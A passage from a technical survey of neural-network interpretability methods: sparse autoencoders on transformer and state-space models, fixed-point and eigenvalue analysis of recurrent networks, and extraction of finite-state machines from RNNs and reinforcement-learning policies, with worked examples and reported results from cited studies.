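Probes and lenses look for concepts that researchers have chosen or that correspond to a word. Sparse autoencoders look for recurring patterns without such a list. They address a problem called superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units, so that one unit responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector x as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

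```
a    = ReLU(W x + b)
x̂    = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + ... + a_n d_n
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (a_1 + a_2 + ... + a_n)
```

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each d is a pattern, usually called a feature, and each a is how strongly that feature is active. The first part of the loss penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises activity, so most of the strengths end up at zero. Some versions drop the second part and keep only the few largest strengths. Researchers then interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

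In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) asked whether Mamba and a transformer learn the same concepts. They used a dictionary of 12,288 features for the residual stream of a small Mamba and one of 32,768 for a small transformer, Pythia, and ran both models on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They matched each Mamba feature to the Pythia feature with the most similar pattern of activity, scoring similarity as the number of tokens that activated both features divided by the number that activated at least one. They classed a Mamba feature as aligned if its best match scored above 0.35, and 99.98 per cent of the features met this threshold.

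That conclusion is much stronger than the data justify. The team set the threshold after seeing the scores, which all fell between 0.23 and 0.41. If two features are each active on 100 tokens, a score of 0.41, the highest, means they share only about 58. Two unrelated features, each active on a random half of all tokens, would score 0.33. The team acknowledges that it had no random baseline and that Pythia's larger dictionary may have inflated the matches.

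A dictionary for the residual stream also misses what a recurrent layer writes into its state. For each token, Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in the Qwen3.5 models, adds the outer product of a key vector and a value vector to a matrix, much as in Koren's recall circuit. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder whose features are also outer products of two vectors, so a feature can replace one of the model's own writes.

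Young tested this by removing a write, inserting the most active feature in its place and comparing the model's final predictions with the originals. Inserting the feature changed the predictions less than deleting the write did at 92.4 per cent of 4,851 positions, and at 88.1 per cent of positions in a small Mamba-2 model. Inserting a random feature usually changed the predictions more than deletion did. The most active feature still typically caused about a third as much change as deletion at layer 9, and more than 70 per cent as much at layers 1 and 17.

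Young also derived how much an inserted feature should change the score of a given word later on:

```
change ≈ size of edit × (product of later forget gates) × (w · q) × (v · u)
```

The feature is the product of the vectors v and w, q is the query that later reads the state, and u is the word's row in the output matrix. For a typical feature among the eight tested, the formula accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in the measured changes. Young then used the formula to choose what to write into the state. With three consecutive edits, each three times as large as the model's own writes, words that the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th appeared in every continuation, up from a third.

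The approach has limits. In a larger Qwen3.5 model, replacing writes with features worked no better than chance, and neither the formula nor the generation edits carried over to Mamba-2. Only 316 of the 2,048 features at the main test site were active on held-out text. When Young repeated the training from different random starting points, fewer than 1 per cent of the features closely matched across runs. A feature can therefore work as a substitute for what the network writes without being a unit the network relies on.

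## Recurrent networks as dynamical systems

Dynamical analysis studies how a network's hidden state changes from step to step, whereas probes and lenses read the state at one moment. It examines where the state settles when the input stops changing, and what it takes to move it away from there. A network with hundreds of units often has a simple arrangement of these resting states, and that arrangement can show how the network stores information.

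### Finding fixed points

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, set out the method that most later studies use. They hypothesized that a network's fixed points, both stable and unstable, and its roughly linear behaviour around them reveal much of how it computes. The procedure has four steps.

1. Hold the input x constant, usually at zero.
2. Pick many starting states, for example states that the network reached on real inputs.
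3. From each one, adjust h to make q(h) = ½‖F(h, x) − h‖² as small as possible.
4. At each point this finds, compute the Jacobian of the next state with respect to the current one, and read its eigenvalues.

The quantity q is half the squared distance that the state moves in one step, so it is zero only at a fixed point. A state where q is tiny but not zero is a slow point, and researchers usually analyse slow points in the same way as fixed points.

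A single unit with a recurrent weight of 2 and no input is enough to try this out:

```
h' = tanh(2h)
```

The equation h = tanh(2h) has three solutions. With one unit, the Jacobian is the slope of the update, which equals 2(1 − h²) at a fixed point.

| Fixed point | Slope | Effect of one step on a small displacement |
|---|---|---|
| −0.957 | 0.17 | Shrinks it to about a sixth |
| 0 | 2 | Doubles it |
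| 0.957 | 0.17 | Shrinks it to about a sixth |

A state of 0.1 moves to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, and then settles at 0.957. Any other positive state also settles there, and any negative state settles at −0.957. The unit therefore keeps only the sign of its starting state, which is one bit of memory. A small input doesn't change this bit. If the state is −0.957 and the unit receives a single input of 1, the state moves to −0.72 and then returns to −0.957. A single input of 2 flips the bit by moving the state to 0.08, from which it rises to 0.957. The maze agent with a recurrent weight of 1.5 stores its cue in the same way.

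Running the network would find the two stable points but almost never the unstable one at 0, because the state moves away from it. Minimising q can find all three. From 0.3, for example, running the network leads to 0.957, whereas minimising q leads to 0. The unstable point matters because it marks the boundary between the two memories.

### Eigenvalues and memory

With many units, the Jacobian has an eigenvalue for each of several directions in the state. A small displacement along one of these directions is multiplied by its eigenvalue λ at every step, so the size of λ determines how long the displacement lasts:

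```
τ = | 1 / ln|λ| |
```

The time constant τ is the number of steps a shrinking displacement takes to fall to 37 per cent of its initial size. An eigenvalue of 0.17 gives a τ of about half a step, 0.99 gives 100 steps and 0.999 gives 1,000. If the eigenvalue is complex, the displacement also rotates, which produces an oscillation.

If every eigenvalue has magnitude less than 1, the fixed point is stable and can store one item from a fixed list, such as "left" or "right". A saddle point attracts the state along some directions and repels it along others. States that approach it leave on one side or the other, so saddles often lie on the boundaries between memories. When all the memories are separate stable points, a finite-state machine can describe the same dynamics.

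A line attractor is a line of fixed points. The eigenvalues for directions across the line are smaller than 1, so the state returns to the line if it is pushed off. One eigenvalue, for the direction along the line, is close to 1, so the state stays wherever an input has pushed it along the line. A network can use the state's position on the line to store a quantity, such as a running total.

An input need not arrive along the line to leave a mark on it. Suppose the Jacobian of a two-unit network is:

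```
J = | 1   0.5 |
    | 0   0   |
```

If an input changes the state by (0, 1), that change becomes (0.5, 0) one step later and then stays the same. A change of (−0.5, 1) becomes (0, 0). The left eigenvector, here (1, 0.5), determines how much of an input the network keeps, and the right eigenvector, (1, 0), is the direction in the state space along which the network keeps it.

### How a network adds up a review

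In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues applied the method to networks that label reviews as positive or negative. They trained four kinds of recurrent network on three datasets, and their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews.

They first recorded the LSTM's hidden states on 1,000 test reviews. Two or three directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation, while the states of an untrained network spread over many more. The state started near the middle of this space and drifted towards one end or the other as the LSTM read a review. "Amazing" and "great" pushed the state one way, "bad" and "horrible" pushed it the other, and neutral words barely moved it.

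The team then searched for fixed points with the input set to zero and found about 500 approximate ones. These lay along a curve that ran in the direction the output layer reads, so moving the network's state along the curve directly changes its output.

The eigenvalues at a typical point showed that nearly all directions faded quickly. The slowest had a time constant (τ) of about 1,000 words, and the next two had a τ of about 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by the end of one, the slowest direction still holds about 84 per cent of what the first word contributed, and a direction with a τ of 100 holds 17 per cent.

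The last step was to work out what each word adds. Close to a fixed point, the effect of a word x on the final state, k steps later, is approximately:

```
effect = λ_1^k r_1 (ℓ_1 · J_inp x) + faster-fading terms
```

J_inp x is the word's immediate effect on the network's state, ℓ_1 selects the part of that effect that the slowest direction keeps, and r_1 is the direction in which the network stores it. Because λ_1 is almost 1, the timing of the word hardly matters. The team computed ℓ_1 · J_inp x for 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words, chosen with a simple word-counting classifier. Positive and negative words gave values with opposite signs, and neutral words gave values near zero. At nearly every fixed point, r_1 also pointed along the curve. The network therefore keeps a running score by moving its state along a line.

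Maheswaranathan and colleagues found this mechanism in almost every combination of network and dataset. One simple recurrent network trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation instead.

The explanation amounts to counting good and bad words, so the networks should be compared with a plain word counter. On Yelp, the word counter scored 93.4 per cent, against 95.0 to 95.8 per cent for the three gated networks. On IMDB film reviews, it beat all four recurrent networks. The line attractor therefore seems to explain most of the networks' accuracy, but not the last few points on Yelp, where phrases such as "not bad" may matter. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's later work on words that change the effect of the next word addresses part of that gap.

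### Seven intents, fewer resting places

*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) studies networks that identify a user's intent from a request such as "Play twenties on Groove Shark". The main dataset, SNIPS, has seven intents with about 2,000 examples each. As a network reads a sentence, its state moves outwards from the starting point, and the final states form seven clusters. The output layer has one weight vector per intent, which points almost exactly at the centre of that intent's cluster.

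Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues searched from more than 25,000 starting states and found fewer stable points than clusters.

| Network | Hidden units | Stable points | Saddle points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 10 | 5 | 16 |
| Simple recurrent | 16 | 4 | 9 |
| GRU | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| GRU | 16 | 3 | 4 |

Three to five stable points can't keep seven intents distinct indefinitely. They probably don't have to, because the network produces its output at the last word, while the state is still moving, so the intents only have to stay distinct for the length of a sentence. If so, the fixed points guide the state without storing the answer, unlike those in the sentiment networks.

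The team also used the clusters to diagnose errors on ATIS, a set of airline queries in which 74 per cent of examples are about flights. A GRU reached 93.7 per cent accuracy overall but misclassified every query about meals, an intent with six training examples. Its meal queries did not form a cluster. Queries about flight numbers did, but the output weights for that intent pointed in a different direction, and the network recognised only two of the eight test examples. Retraining the output layer alone might therefore fix the flight-number errors but not the meal errors. With so few test examples, the diagnosis for any one rare intent is tentative. The team also did not report fixed points for ATIS, so the diagnosis is based on the final states and not on the dynamics that lead to them.

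### Do networks find the same solution?

If all networks trained on a task learned the same dynamics, an explanation of one would apply to the others. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared many networks on three tasks. The geometry of their activity varied considerably with the architecture and activation function, but the arrangement of their fixed points varied much less. These arrangements can be compared only between networks with the same number of fixed points, as the vast majority had on these tasks.

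Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, found the same agreement and then tried to break it. For each of three tasks, they trained 40 ordinary networks from different random starting points, and all of them reached the solution already known from earlier studies. They then trained new networks with a penalty for resembling a reference network:

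```
loss = task error + λ · S(new activity, reference activity)
```

S measures how much of the reference network's activity a linear map can reconstruct from the new network's activity. The activity that drives the output is removed first, since any network that solves the task must share it.

| Task | Ordinary networks | Penalised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Add up one of two noisy signals, as a cue directs | A line of fixed points for each cue | Oscillations, with only unstable fixed points |
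| Remember the sign of the last pulse on each of three channels | Eight stable points at the corners of a cube, with saddles between them | Oscillations, with the corner points missing or unstable |
| Remember an angle during a delay | A ring of fixed points | A rotating pattern that keeps the angles in order |

The cube is the one-unit example three times over: three bits have eight combinations, and each gets its own stable point.

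The penalised networks usually did slightly worse under the conditions they had trained on, but some did better in harder ones. On the angle task, one of them clearly beat the ordinary networks when noise and delay were both large, but did worse with short delays. These differences make it unlikely that the oscillations are just another form of the usual solution.

The evidence comes from only two penalised networks per task, but a few counterexamples are enough to show that the tasks don't require fixed-point memory. The agreement among ordinary networks must come largely from how people train them. Fixed-point memory is still a good first guess for explaining an ordinarily trained network, but it is a poor basis for concluding that a brain, or a network trained in some other way, must work like that too.

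Ordinary training doesn't always lead to agreement either. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (Yamaguti and Nakamura, 2026), 20 networks learned to switch their output between four frequency bands. A brief pulse indicated the band, and the network then had to keep the rhythm going by itself. The output was the average activity of 100 units, and the training loss measured only how much of the output's power fell in the right band.

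The 20 networks switched from the 8–13 Hz band to the 14–29 Hz band in two ways that cannot be told apart from the output alone. Seven networks damped the slower oscillation in their units. In the other 13, the units kept oscillating at the slower rate but out of step with one another, so the oscillations cancelled in the average.

Yamaguti and Nakamura also ran a fixed-point analysis on one network. Its average activity differed between the two fastest rhythms, and they found a different unstable fixed point near each average. One had an eigenvalue of size 1.008 that turned the state by about 10 degrees per step. At 1,000 steps per second, that is 27.7 Hz, inside the 14–29 Hz band. The other fixed point's eigenvalue gave 34.4 Hz, inside the 30–50 Hz band. When they let the network run freely from each average, it oscillated at 26.6 and 32.0 Hz, fairly close to the frequencies predicted by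 the eigenvalues.

Some features did hold across all or nearly all the networks. For example, the two fastest rhythms depended on the fastest-responding units. Freezing the fastest tenth of the units at their average activity typically eliminated both rhythms, while freezing the slowest tenth left most of their power. The authors warn against drawing conclusions from a single training run, which also applies to their own fixed-point analysis.

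### Differences that activity does not reveal

Two networks with the same dynamics can still differ, and low-rank networks are simple enough that we can see exactly how. Their recurrent weight matrix is the sum of a few rank-one matrices, each the product of two vectors. With only one such matrix, the weights are u vᵀ. The vector v determines what the network reads from its current state, and u is the direction in which it writes the result back.

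Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, proved that four numbers fully determine the behaviour of a linear network of this kind, however many units it has. Each number is the overlap, or scaled dot product, of either the reading vector v or the output weights z with either the input weights m or the writing vector u. Six other numbers, including the lengths of the four vectors, don't affect behaviour but do affect how the network learns.

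Suppose a single unit's recurrent weight is the product u·v, with v = 0. The weight is then 0 whether u is 1 or 3, so the unit's activity is the same in both cases. The first training step changes v in proportion to u, and therefore changes the weight in proportion to u², so the weight changes nine times as much when u is 3 as when u is 1.

Ger and Barak built two larger networks in this way. Their activity followed the same course and their outputs matched, even with noise added to the input. When training resumed, one improved steadily, while the other plateaued before improving. A description of the fixed points would have been the same for both networks, so it would not have predicted this difference.

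In nonlinear networks, some of the six numbers begin to affect behaviour, but others remain hidden and can keep a record of past training. The researchers simulated pairs of identical networks, trained the two members of each pair on different tasks, and then trained both on the same third task. With a little noise added, a classifier could identify a network's first task from the hidden numbers, but not from the numbers that determine its behaviour. They concentrate on rank-one networks. The theory extends to higher ranks, but the number of overlaps then grows with the square of the rank. The nonlinear version of the theory assumes that the weights keep a bell-shaped distribution during training.

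### When the network controls its own input

All these analyses treat the input as given. An agent's actions change its input, and the stability of the network alone can then be misleading. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, trained networks to steer a moving mass to a target and hold it there. The network observes the position but not the velocity:

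```
position' = position + velocity
velocity' = velocity + push
```

One network learned in a closed loop, where its pushes on the mass affected its later inputs. An identical network learned in an open loop, by copying a trained network's responses to random inputs.

In the first of three stages, the closed-loop network learned to push against the current position, so that push = −k × position. The network and the mass together then have eigenvalues 1 ± i√k. If k is 0.04, the eigenvalues have magnitude of about 1.02, and the mass's swings grow by a factor of about 2.7 over a 50-step episode. A fixed-point search on the network alone would miss these growing swings, because the recurrent weights have almost no effect at this stage and the network has a single stable point for any constant input.

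To stop the swings, the network needs the velocity, which it can estimate only by comparing positions over time. During the second stage, its recurrent weights developed this ability while its performance hardly improved. The stage ended when the largest eigenvalues of the joint system fell below 1 in magnitude. In the third stage, the network learned to bring the mass to the target quickly and without swinging.

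Ger and Barak attribute the plateau to a conflict between controlling the mass in the next few steps and keeping it stable in the long run. Their theory predicts that shorter training episodes favour immediate control and longer ones favour stability, and the networks' eigenvalues moved as predicted.

The open-loop network's copying error fell only about tenfold over training. When the researchers let it control the mass, its performance improved at first, then became much worse, and finally recovered. Both networks ended up with similar control policies, although they learned them differently. The mathematical analysis assumes a linear, rank-one network and exact gradients, but nonlinear networks went through similar stages. The analysis does not cover sparse rewards, which are common in reinforcement learning.

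### Limits of the method

Fixed points depend on the input. In the one-unit example, any constant input above about 0.53 removes the negative fixed point, so a search at zero input finds a memory that would disappear under such an input. A network reading a sentence receives a new input at every word. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues describe a full analysis as finding the fixed points, studying the linear dynamics around them, and then working out how changing inputs deflect the state, but they concentrate on the fixed points.

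*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) directly tracks a moving fixed point in the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that processes an image over a series of internal steps. The fixed point shifts at each step, and the state follows one step behind. All the eigenvalues have magnitude below 1, yet some disturbances grow before they fade. The same can happen with a two-unit Jacobian with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5). Both eigenvalues are 0.5, but a displacement of (0, 1) becomes (2, 0.5) after one step. Untrained versions of the network also had stable fixed points, so stability alone is not evidence that a network has learned anything.

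Slow points can be mistaken for memories. If the one-unit network holds −0.957 and then receives a constant input of 0.55, it no longer has a negative fixed point. But its state moves past −0.7 at less than 0.01 per step and stays negative for 25 steps, so the network would appear to remember in a 20-step test. Researchers exclude such cases by setting a limit on q, but the limits vary. *JEDI* (2026) uses 10⁻¹⁵ for a network trained on a memory task and 10⁻⁹ for recordings from the motor cortex. The definition of q also varies. The sentiment study divides the squared distance by the number of units, whereas the intent study halves it. Both use a limit of 10⁻⁸, which in a network with 100 units would allow the state to move 0.001 per step under the first definition and 0.00014 under the second.

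Linear approximations are accurate only near the point they are taken around. Around 0, the one-unit network doubles small displacements, so the approximation predicts that 0.1 will grow to 1.6 in four steps. The real state reaches 0.85 and can never exceed 1. In the sentiment LSTM, the approximation was off by about 10 per cent after a single word, even when it was taken around the nearest fixed point each time. These errors built up over a review, and the linearised network classified far less accurately than the original. Linear dynamics can still do the task, since a linear model trained from scratch was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM. The theorem that usually justifies linearisation also excludes eigenvalues of exactly size 1, which a perfect line attractor would have.

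Size is the main obstacle to using the method on current language models. The intent study needed 25,000 starting states for networks with at most 16 hidden units, and even then researchers can't be sure that the search found every fixed point. The larger Mamba-2 model that Yarden and colleagues tested has 59 million state values, so its full Jacobian would have about 3.5 quadrillion entries.

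## Extracting finite-state machines from recurrent networks and policies

A finite-state machine can describe a network whose memories are separate stable points, and it is often simple enough to draw as a few circles and arrows. Researchers most often extract a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), which starts in a fixed state, moves to exactly one next state on each input symbol, and accepts or rejects a string depending on its final state. For example, a DFA that recognises strings of a's and b's with an even number of a's needs two states, "even" and "odd". Each a switches the state, each b leaves it unchanged, and the machine accepts if it ends in "even".

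A single recurrent unit can do the same job if the input symbol selects its recurrent weight:

```
on a:  h' = tanh(−2h)
on b:  h' = tanh(2h)
```

The unit's value h starts at 0.5, and the unit accepts a string if h ends above zero. On the string aab, h moves to −0.76, 0.91 and 0.95. Because h never repeats exactly, its values don't form a finite list of states, and an extraction method has to group them by sign, which is all that matters.

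### Cutting the state space into cells

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, divide the range of each unit into q equal intervals, which cuts the state space of a network with N units into q^N cells. Starting from the cell that contains the network's initial state, they feed in each symbol, record which cell the new hidden state falls in, and repeat this from every new cell. Each cell reached becomes a state of the machine, and the first hidden state to reach a cell represents all others in it. When there are no new cells, they use a standard minimisation algorithm to merge states that give the same outputs for every further input sequence.

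For the one-unit network, dividing the range from −1 to 1 into two intervals gives the right machine directly. Ten intervals give five states, which minimisation reduces to the same two. But adding intervals can make the result worse. If the weights were −1.03 and 1.03 and the unit started at 0.29, its activation would stay near 0.29 or −0.29. Two intervals would still give the right machine, but three would put both values in the middle interval, and the extracted machine would have one state and accept every string.

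Omlin and Giles therefore try q = 2, 3 and so on, and keep the first machine that labels every training string correctly. They tested this rule on 25 networks with eight units, trained on 1,000 strings from a language with a ten-state DFA. On random strings of 1,000 symbols, the error rate was 4.59 per cent for the networks, 0.02 per cent for the machines chosen by the rule, and 4.41 per cent for other machines that fitted the training strings equally well. The networks did worse than the chosen machines because the networks' hidden states drift on long strings. Extraction is therefore a good way to recover the language, but a machine that outperforms its network does not faithfully reproduce the network's behaviour.

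The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. With only two intervals per unit, 50 units give about 10^15 cells. Clustering the hidden states avoids this, but the researcher usually has to choose the number of clusters in advance. Both methods fix the partition before extraction begins, so they cannot split a cell that turns out to be too coarse.

### Learning a machine by asking questions

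*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) refines the partition during extraction. It uses L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns a DFA by asking a teacher whether a given string belongs to the language and whether a proposed DFA is correct. If the DFA is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample, which is a string that the DFA mislabels.

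Here the trained network is the teacher, and it can label any string. For the even-a's network, five labels are enough to propose a first finite-state machine.

| String | Network's label | What L* concludes |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Accept | This is the first state, "even" |
| a | Reject | No existing state fits, so this is a second state, "odd" |
| b | Accept | From "even", b leads back to "even" |
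| aa | Accept | From "odd", a leads to "even" |
| ab | Reject | From "odd", b leads back to "odd" |

Checking the whole proposal is harder, because there are infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues compare the proposal with a rough machine that abstracts the network. They build this machine from cells, as before, but start with one cell that covers the whole state space.

1. At the start, the network's state of 0.5 is in the only cell, and the proposed machine is in "even".
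2. After an a, the network's state of −0.76 is in the same cell, but the proposed machine is in "odd". One cell now matches two different states, so either the proposal or the partition is wrong.
3. The algorithm runs the network on strings that should separate the two states, here the empty string and a. The network accepts the empty string and rejects a, as the proposal predicts.
4. The partition is therefore too coarse, and the algorithm splits the cell between 0.5 and −0.76.
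5. The comparison restarts with two cells, finds no conflict and ends.

If the network had contradicted the proposal in step 3 on some string, that string would have been a counterexample. Suppose the network wrongly accepted aaa but was otherwise correct. Given aaa as a counterexample, L* could append aa to each string and test the result. The strings a and ab both led to "odd" before, but the network accepts aaa and rejects abaa, so a and ab now need separate states.

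In larger networks, a classifier with a curved boundary makes each split, adding one cell at a time. The first split is more aggressive, cutting along up to ten units at once so that the search does not stop too early. Every counterexample is a string on which the network disagrees with the proposal, so each state in the final machine reflects a real difference in the network's behaviour. However, the method does not guarantee that the final machine matches the network, because the proposal and the abstraction can agree while both are wrong about it.

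The usual benchmark is the Tomita grammars, seven simple languages over two symbols. Weiss and colleagues recovered all seven from GRUs in under two seconds each. They then trained 54 networks on random languages and allowed 30 seconds per extraction. For 36 of these networks, extraction finished in time and recovered exactly the target language. The table shows some of the results, with three networks in each row.

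| Networks | States in the target DFA | States in the extracted DFAs | Average agreement with the network on strings of 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, 500 units | 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 99.9% |
| GRU, 50 units | 10 | 11, 11, 155 | 99.9% |
| LSTM, 50 units | 5 | 68, 59, 115 | 99.9% |
| LSTM, 500 units | 10 | 10, 9, 10 | 93.4% |
| LSTM, 100 units | 5 | 5, 5, 2 | 93.5% |

In the last row, one comparison ended too early and accepted a two-state machine. The machines with 59 or more states agree well with their networks but are too large to understand at a glance. Omlin and Giles's method did far worse on networks like these. With two intervals per unit and a limit of 1,000 seconds, it did not finish, often produced more than 60,000 states, and covered almost none of the strings of 1,000 symbols.

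Balanced brackets are a harder test, because no finite-state machine can count to unlimited depth. Each machine that L* produced handled brackets up to some depth, and each counterexample typically raised that depth by one, up to eight. When the counterexamples came from random sampling instead, the machines reached a depth of only two or three.

One of the counterexamples was a string with unbalanced brackets that the GRU accepted, although it had labelled all of its roughly 44,700 training strings correctly. Three other networks had perfect scores on their training sets and 2,000-string test sets, but extraction found errors in all three.

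| Task | Strings the network wrongly accepted | What is wrong with them | Last machine extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | 25.net, 2hs.net | No @ sign | 134 states, close to random on the training strings |
| Letters mixed with the digits 1 to 5 in order | aca11, blw11 | The digits 2 to 5 are missing | 118 states, at least 99.9% agreement |
| Lists in the JSON data format | [0,F | No closing bracket | 441 states, 100% agreement on the strings tested |

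Extraction failed to explain the email network but worked very well for testing it. It found short strings that the network misclassified, such as 25.net, whereas random sampling found no errors in 400 seconds. Testing may be the method's most practical use, since a few such strings are much easier to act on than a diagram with 441 states.

L* also needs a finite list of input symbols, which rules out inputs such as sensor readings. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) addresses this with machines whose transitions can cover infinitely many inputs, including vectors of real numbers. Its algorithm is passive, meaning it learns without querying a teacher.

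### Merging states

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, also do without equivalence queries. They start with a machine that is far too large and shrink it. They run the network on a small set of strings and build a prefix tree, which has one state for every beginning of every string. They then merge two states if the network gives both the same label and their hidden states point in nearly the same direction:

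```
cos(h_1, h_2) > 1 − κ,   with κ = 0.01
```

Suppose the tree for the even-a's network is built from the strings aab and ba. Its six states are the empty string, a, aa, aab, b and ba. Merging leaves two states, "even" and "odd", with three of the four transitions. Neither string has a b after an odd number of a's, so the machine has no transition for b from "odd" until the tree includes a string such as ab.

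With the threshold κ at 0.5, Merrill and Tsilivis merged too many states and got a machine that accepted only the empty string. A very strict threshold gave a correct machine with many redundant states, which minimisation then removed. For simple recurrent networks trained on the Tomita languages, 300 strings were enough to recover the first six languages every time. On the seventh, the machines agreed with the network on 99.6 per cent of strings and were fully correct in three runs out of five. A clustering method also recovered the first six but scored only 57 per cent on the seventh.

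Merrill and Tsilivis also found, more surprisingly, that the machines became easier to extract when they kept training the networks after they had reached perfect accuracy on held-out strings. The networks reached that accuracy within one or two passes through the data. For the sixth language, Merrill and Tsilivis needed far fewer strings to recover the correct machine after 20 passes than after 2, although the network's accuracy was 100 per cent both times. For the first six languages, the merged machines also tended to shrink as training went on.

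They tentatively suggest that the weights keep growing and push the tanh units towards −1 and 1, so hidden states that play the same role end up with almost the same values. In the one-unit network, for example, reading b's with a weight of 2 moves the hidden state from 0.5 to 0.76, 0.91 and then 0.95. With a weight of 4, it moves from 0.5 to 0.96 and then 0.999. Two networks with the same perfect score can therefore differ in how closely they resemble a finite-state machine.

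*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) applies a stricter version of the merging rule to a parity task similar to the even-a's example. It treats two input sequences as the same state if they produce the same hidden vector. Merging them is safe because the network will respond identically to any further input.

### Machines for policies

A policy chooses actions instead of accepting or rejecting strings, so researchers extract a Moore machine, in which each state has an action. Observations such as game screens are also a problem, because they don't come from a short list of symbols. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) solves both problems by changing the network.

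1. They run a trained recurrent policy and record its hidden states and the features it computes from each observation.
2. They train two small networks, one for hidden states and one for features, to compress each vector into a code and rebuild it. Each unit of the code can only be −1, 0 or 1. These networks are the quantised bottlenecks.
3. They insert both bottlenecks into the policy, so that everything it remembers or sees passes through a code.
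4. If the score drops, they fine-tune the new network to match the original policy's action probabilities.
5. They run it again, list every code that occurs, record the transitions between them and minimise the resulting machine.

The code units use the function φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x). Its slope at zero is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, so a unit can settle on 0 more easily than with an ordinary tanh.

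On artificial tasks whose smallest machine is known, Koul and colleagues recovered that machine in 11 of 12 settings. But the result can depend heavily on the size of the code. For the fifth Tomita grammar, a code of 8 units produced a machine with 115 states and 96 per cent accuracy, while a code of 16 units produced the correct 4-state machine.

They then applied the method to six Atari games. The table shows their results with a 64-unit code for memory and a 100-unit code for observations.

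| Game | Original score | Machine's score | States before minimisation | States after | Observation symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 380 | 4 | 12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 49 | 33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,335 | 1,495 | 8 | 29 |

With other code sizes, the Pong machine had only three states, one for each action. Each observation led to the same state regardless of the previous state, so the policy seemed not to use its memory. The Freeway and Bowling policies did not use the screen. The Freeway policy always moved up, and the Bowling policy played an opening sequence of actions and then repeated a loop. Koul and colleagues point out that this would be hard to notice by watching the Bowling agent play.

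The lower scores in Breakout and Space Invaders came from rare situations that the bottlenecks reconstructed badly, so a machine can copy a policy well almost all the time and still score lower. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board, but the machine never pressed it and the game timed out.

### What minimised machines hide

Two of the same researchers and their colleagues later argued, in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul et al., 2021), that minimised machines are a poor starting point for understanding a policy, because minimisation merges states whenever the logic allows it, regardless of what the states mean. For example, they show Ms. Pac-Man frames from the beginning, middle and end of a game that all lead out of a single state.

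They instead start from the full machine and simplify only how it looks. For example, a run of states with no branches becomes a single arrow, and parallel arrows between two states become one. This leaves the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. To see what a decision depends on, they take two observations that lead to different branches and apply integrated gradients to one, with the other as the reference. For each feature in which the observations differ, the scores add up to that difference.

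For one Pong machine with 384 states, this left a single decision point, which the agent reached once per round. The two screens that led to different branches were almost identical. The ball starts in a slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the policy had learned a separate sequence of moves for each. A heat map highlighting the ball would have looked like evidence of skilled play.

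Danesh and colleagues test whether such decisions matter by removing one branch at a time, starting with the least used, and making the agent follow the most common branch instead. If the agent still scores about as well, they leave the branch out.

| Task | States | Decision points before pruning | Decision points after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 2,479 | 4 | 0 | 404 | 404 |
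| Ms. Pac-Man | 728 | 43 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,060 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | 2 | −77.1 | −80.7 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 180.4 | 172.2 |

In all seven Atari games tested, no decision points remained, and a fixed list of actions scored as well as the policy. Policies trained with a different algorithm, R2D2, gave the same result.

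This seems to contradict Koul's account of Pong, in which the policy reacted to the screen and needed no memory. Both can be true because the games were deterministic. If every game unfolds in the same way, the screen and the time step can each be inferred from the other, so a rule based on either one produces the same play. Only changing the game could show which one the network relies on. Pruning does not settle this, because it tests whether a decision was necessary for the score, not whether the network was using the observation.

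In the control tasks, which have some randomness, the decisions did matter. The pruned CartPole machine pushes left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then pushes right. In Lunar Lander, most decision points survived pruning, and the machine remained too large to summarise. When the team added randomness to the Atari games, the machines mostly split into many states that different episodes did not share. Danesh and colleagues suggest that the method may be inadequate, or that the policies may really consist of many memorised sequences.

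### Whether the machine belongs to the network

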